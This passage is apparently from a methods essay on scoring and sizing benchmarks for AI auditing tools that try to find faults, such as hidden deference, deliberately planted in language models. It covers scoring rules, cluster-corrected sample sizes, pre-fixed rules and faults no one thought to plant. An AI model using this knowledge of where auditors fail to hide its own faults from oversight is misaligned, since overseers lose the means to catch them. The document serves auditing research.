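TrojAI used cross-entropy, which penalizes an auditor more the more confident she was in the wrong answer. If she gives probability c that a model is faulty, her penalty is

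−ln c if it is faulty, and −ln(1 − c) if it is clean.

Suppose an auditor gives each of ten models a 90% chance of being faulty, and seven are. Her average cross-entropy penalty is 0.76, compared with 0.69 if she had said 50% every time and 0.61 if she had said 70%. Someone who says 50% for every model in a half-faulty suite is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about which models are faulty. Cross-entropy rewards both calibration and information. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty, so organizers should cap confidence at, say, 99%.

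TrojAI also reported AUROC, which depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models. Lowering all of an auditor's 90% ratings to 70% would leave AUROC unchanged as long as the order stayed the same. Comparing the two scores helps show whether the auditor can't tell the models apart or can tell them apart but states too much or too little confidence, which is easier to fix.

The confidence an auditor should state also depends on how common faults are. If the evidence justifies 70% confidence that a model is faulty when half the models in the suite are, the same evidence justifies only about 11% when 5% are. Organizers should therefore tell every auditor the expected share of faulty models, but not the exact number, because auditors could use it to work out the last few answers.

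### How many independent tests?

AuditBench's 896 audits per tool cover only 14 behaviours, with 64 audits of each. Audits of the same behaviour tend to have similar results. For example, the agent using chat alone nearly always found concern for animal welfare but usually missed deference. Treating all 896 audits as independent would exaggerate how much they reveal about new behaviours.

The usual correction for such clusters comes from survey research, and the cultural-values benchmark *GYROval* (2026) applies it to language models. With n results in clusters of size m, and a correlation ρ between results in the same cluster, the effective number of independent results is

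n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, AuditBench's 896 audits are worth

896 / (1 + 63 × 0.5) ≈ 28.

For a tool that succeeds half the time, the standard error is then about 9.5 percentage points instead of 1.7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a smaller version of the same problem in ordinary language model tests. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

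More runs hardly help. The table uses the same ρ throughout.

| Behaviours | Models per behaviour | Runs per model | Audits | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 56 | 22 |
| 14 | 4 | 16 | 896 | 28 |
| 14 | 4 | 1,000 | 56,000 | 28 |
| 28 | 4 | 1 | 112 | 45 |
| 56 | 1 | 16 | 896 | 105 |

With 28 behaviours, 112 audits would tell us more about a tool's performance on new behaviours than AuditBench's 896 audits of 14 behaviours. This is a simplification, since two audits of the same model are probably more alike than audits of two models with the same behaviour, but it shows that a limited number of audits should cover more behaviours rather than repeat runs on the same ones. Repeated runs still help measure precisely how a tool performs on the 14 behaviours. They also help diagnose failures, because a tool that finds a fault in 8 of 16 runs needs a different fix from one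 that never finds it.

Comparisons between tools are a little more reliable, because every tool audits the same models. Miller recommends subtracting one tool's score from the other's on each item before calculating the standard error, which removes the variation due to some items being easier for every tool. With the 28 effective audits above, the standard error of scaffolded text completion's 22.5-point lead over ordinary chat would be about 13 points if the tools' scores were uncorrelated and 9 if their correlation were 0.5. The lead is probably real, but a 10-point lead could easily be due to chance.

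For AuditBench, this means only 14 differences, one per behaviour. *GYROval* cites a rough minimum of 50 clusters for the usual corrected standard errors, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate may have a rate of 8–12%.

A designer can estimate the necessary number in advance. Suppose that the difference between two tools varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points, and she wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead. She needs the lead to be about 2.8 standard errors, so the number of behaviours is

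(2.8 × 30 / 10)² ≈ 71.

Seventy behaviours is about five times as many as AuditBench has. They have to be different enough that success on one leaves real doubt about the next, so seventy slightly different names for deference wouldn't count.

### Fix the rule, then make the models

Even a large benchmark gives inflated scores if people choose thresholds after seeing the results. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) offers a good example of how to keep track of such choices. Its method, PROBE, estimates a treatment's effect when there are several indirect measurements of a confounder but no direct one. It tries many ways of dividing up these measurements and uses a cutoff to discard unsuitable divisions.

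The cutoff that worked on simulated data gave no estimate in several analyses with real covariates, so Jung replaced it. He settled on the new rule before generating ten datasets from Twins and ten from IHDP, so he calls those tests prospective. He calls the results on nine datasets from the 2016 competition exploratory because he had already seen those datasets when he chose the rule, although the same program produced all three sets of estimates.

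On Twins, PROBE had the smallest error of any method that wasn't given the hidden confounder. On IHDP, its average error was 1.67 times that of an older neural-network method, but with only ten datasets, the 90% interval for this ratio ran from 0.78 to 2.78. Fixing the rule in advance protects against choices that flatter a method, but estimates from a small test are still imprecise.

Later, a run on Twins exposed a bias, and Jung added another step to the method. He then tested the finished method on 100 previously unused Twins datasets. Researchers can therefore keep improving a method, as long as they test each change on new data.

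Jung's software also enforces the rules. Before a confirmation run, it saves the design and a digital fingerprint of every program file, and a later run stops if any of them has changed. Failed runs stay in the record. In one experiment, a competing method ran out of time on two of 20 datasets, and the automatic summary reported a failure. Jung reran those two cases and labelled the result amended.

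For the deference benchmark, the organizers would fix the auditor's prompts, tools and cutoffs, along with the scoring program, before training the test models. An AI auditor that crashes or runs out of tokens would count as having missed the fault unless a rule set beforehand covered such failures. The conclusions the organizers can draw depend on how the test models differ from the earlier ones. New seeds guard against luck, new proxies show whether a tool works on other objectives, and a new recipe can expose a tool's reliance on side effects of planting. Jung's new datasets came from the same generators as the old ones, so they served the same purpose as new seeds.

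Exploratory work is still useful for deciding what to test next. After their game ended, Taylor and colleagues tried several more techniques, already knowing the answers. Some techniques looked promising, but the researchers do not treat this as strong evidence that blinded auditors would have won by using them.

### Faults that nobody thought of

These settings vary only the properties that a designer thought of. An unknown fault may differ from every planted one in a way that no setting controls, and training more planted models won't reveal how often auditors would miss it.

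A benchmark contains only faults that someone thought to plant, so its scores can't give a miss rate for unknown faults. But it can still rule tools out. If a tool can't find deference in a model that copies 70% of wrong suggestions without hiding it, there is little reason to trust the tool when it reports no subtler fault. A held-out recipe from an outside team adds some evidence about unfamiliar faults, because its models are new to the people who built the tools. A large drop in detection on those models would give reason to expect drops elsewhere. A small drop would be only mildly reassuring, since the outside team also planted only what it could think of.

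The designer can at least publish a list of what the benchmark leaves out. Dorie and colleagues did this for the 2016 competition, listing complications such as errors in the covariates, related patients and datasets of different sizes. Later competitions added some of these. A list for the deference benchmark would include goals that affect behaviour only over weeks of work, and proxies that control behaviour only when several unusual conditions occur together.
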